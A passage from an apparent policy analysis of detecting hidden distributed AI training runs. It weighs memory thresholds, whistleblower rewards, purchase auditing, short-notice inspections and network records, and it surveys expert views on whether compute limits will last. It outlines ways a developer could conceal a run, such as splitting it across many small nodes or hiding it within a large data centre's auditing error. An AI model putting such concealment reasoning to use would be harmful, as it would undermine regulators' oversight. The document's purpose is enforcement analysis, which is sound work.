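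Rahman expects the developer to need about five times as many nodes to train a model of equal quality. This is consistent with a cost increase of only half because the nodes would also be smaller. Under the memory limit, Rahman's example node of 4,000 GB would shrink from 50 chips to 16, so five times as many nodes would contain 1.6 times as many chips.

The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money. A company that can spend $31 million can often find another $15 million, but going from 34 sites to about 170 means more leases, more repairs and more people who know about the operation.

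However, the threshold would not raise costs in some of the cases where it is most needed. The two-node run that passes 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million already uses nodes with exactly 1,280 GB. So do Rahman's cheapest runs to 10^25 FLOP at 300 Mbps and at 1 Gbps, and the 1 Gbps run costs only $12.9 million. The amendment would mainly raise costs for large runs on slower connections, where the developer needs big models to make up for the slow speeds.

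The burden on others is small, as Rahman says. Research workstations with four to eight chips and older eight-chip servers with 640 GB fall well below the threshold. Eight newer chips with 192 GB each exceed it, but they also exceed the existing limit on computing speed, so their owners would have to register anyway.

### Informers, purchases and inspections

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware and would work against chips already in use. Rahman's model is the programme of the American securities regulator, which pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The case for it is that a distributed run needs people to install and repair machines at many sites, and any of them might talk. If n people know about a run and each has a chance p of reporting it,

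chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with ten people and 95 per cent with 300. Rahman's argument is convincing for runs with hundreds or thousands of nodes, which is the scale Rahman has in mind. For a run of 34 nodes, which needs only a handful of people, the "high" grade seems too generous unless the reward makes each of them much more likely to come forward. A reward of 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might tempt a technician more than a well-paid engineer. It would also be hard for one country to offer a reward to people working for another country's government.

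American law is moving towards whistleblower programmes, but only for chip smuggling. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on 20 May 2026, according to Fang (2026) in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, describes financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation for people who report breaches of export controls. The act would not cover someone who reported an unlawful training run on lawfully bought chips, and Rahman proposes a parallel programme for such cases.

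Financial investigators could look for the chip purchases. Banks already watch for customers who split payments to stay below reporting limits, and auditors could look for organisations that split chip orders in the same way. Rahman considers very large spending easy to detect when private companies in market economies do it, and gives as examples a $441 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B and runs costing billions. It is less obvious that smaller runs would be easy to detect. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips to the Chinese market in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, and spending of $31 million is about 1.3 per cent of that. The two-node run costs no more than an ordinary order from a university or a medium-sized company.

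Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites at short notice. Rahman cites the precedent of the nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. That pace would suit a short list of sites but would be far too slow for the roughly 230,000 lines that simple metering would flag in a large country. Domestic inspectors could, however, make many more visits.

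Inspections need to happen at short notice because a small node is easy to move. Rehman, who has no legal training, noticed that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, and only as one option among several. One successful visit can be very useful, since the machines may hold the model, the training records or the addresses of other nodes. But some training methods continue when nodes drop out, so closing sites one by one may give the developer time to replace them. Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

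### Network records after a lead

Inspectors can coordinate visits only if they know where the other sites are, and here network records could help even if they are useless for the initial search. Most of the false alarms in a nationwide search arise because almost every line is innocent to begin with. A tip or a suspicious chip purchase changes the starting point:

odds after the traffic test = odds before × d / f

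Here d is the share of real nodes that the test detects and f is the share of other sites that it wrongly flags. Suppose a tip gives a site a 5 per cent chance of being a node, and the test has the same 99 per cent detection rate and 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate as in the earlier example. A positive result then raises the chance to 98 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the nationwide search.

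That is the favourable case, since sites that attract suspicion tend to be offices with servers, many of which send a lot of data for lawful reasons. If the test wrongly flagged a fifth of them, a positive result would raise the chance from 5 to only 21 per cent. This could justify an inspection but would not prove much.

Records would be more useful for checking an owner's explanation and for finding partners. If the owner says that the machines make nightly backups, the provider's records should show large transfers at night and little else. Investigators could list the addresses that the site contacts repeatedly and ask who else contacts them. One week of recording on a single line, under a court order, would show any regular partners, because a node that synchronised every 21 minutes, as in the Covenant-72B run, would do so about 480 times in that week. Investigators therefore wouldn't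 need years of stored data on every customer.

The trail of records may still end at an intermediary, such as a commercial storage service, or at a foreign provider that refuses to cooperate. MIRI expects developers to make the links between nodes hard to follow, and says only that inspections may find evidence connecting one node to the rest. Records are more useful for locating machines than for proving what they do. Proof still requires access to the machines or to people who worked on them.

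### Whether compute rules will survive

Analysts disagree about how urgent the problem is. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears of concealment were overstated because few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model. According to the article, future models will probably need about ten times as much compute, which would make the hardware harder to gather and easier to track. It also suggests having cloud companies share information with the government so that nobody could split a training run among them unnoticed.

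Kryś and colleagues largely agree about the frontier. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but not how many they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement volunteers discover. They expect export controls to stay relevant and suggest extending them to memory speed and to the networking equipment inside a node. The evidence so far supports them, since the largest documented training run over the internet was about a thousand times smaller than the largest run whose compute is known.

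Rahman sees an enforcement gap that grows with each advance in training methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives broader reasons for scepticism about chip controls, including better algorithms and a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It concludes that developers will get round any single point of control, an objection that applies equally to relying on a registry alone or on a cap.

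Much of the dispute disappears once one distinguishes the advancing frontier from a fixed threshold. Rahman cites an estimate that pretraining methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. On Rahman's figures, the hardware for a hidden run would then cost $31 million instead of $3.8 billion. The developer would need to know the better methods, which leading companies do not publish in full, and those companies would by then have stronger models. Heim and Pilz could therefore remain right that nobody can secretly train a frontier model, even as more developers became able to secretly train the equivalent of today's frontier models.

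Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that frontier models already take less compute to train than many people assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on the company's pretraining. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the release also says that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The post adds that a clarification on Twitter confirmed that this includes the later stages of training, and calls the figure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply points out that the claim covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so its strongest may have used more. Rahman's simulated developer can reach 10^26 FLOP with small nodes, but at a price that only a state or a very large company could pay. The resulting model would be only as good as one from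 a well-planned data-centre run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken the argument for not worrying about distributed training, because it requires machines to communicate less often. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the effect of reinforcement learning was highly uncertain.

Some newer proposals rely less on thresholds. Kaplan discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories should agree on limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, this would account for more efficient methods, but it depends on developers reporting their results. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what data centres do are not ready, so a pause today would probably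 mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Satellites would not detect a site as small as an office with 16 chips.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes into making models more capable. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. At a single site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the largest today, that error is 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 77 times what the 34-node run needs. A company with such a site could hide the run in its own data centre, where limits on household connections would not affect it.
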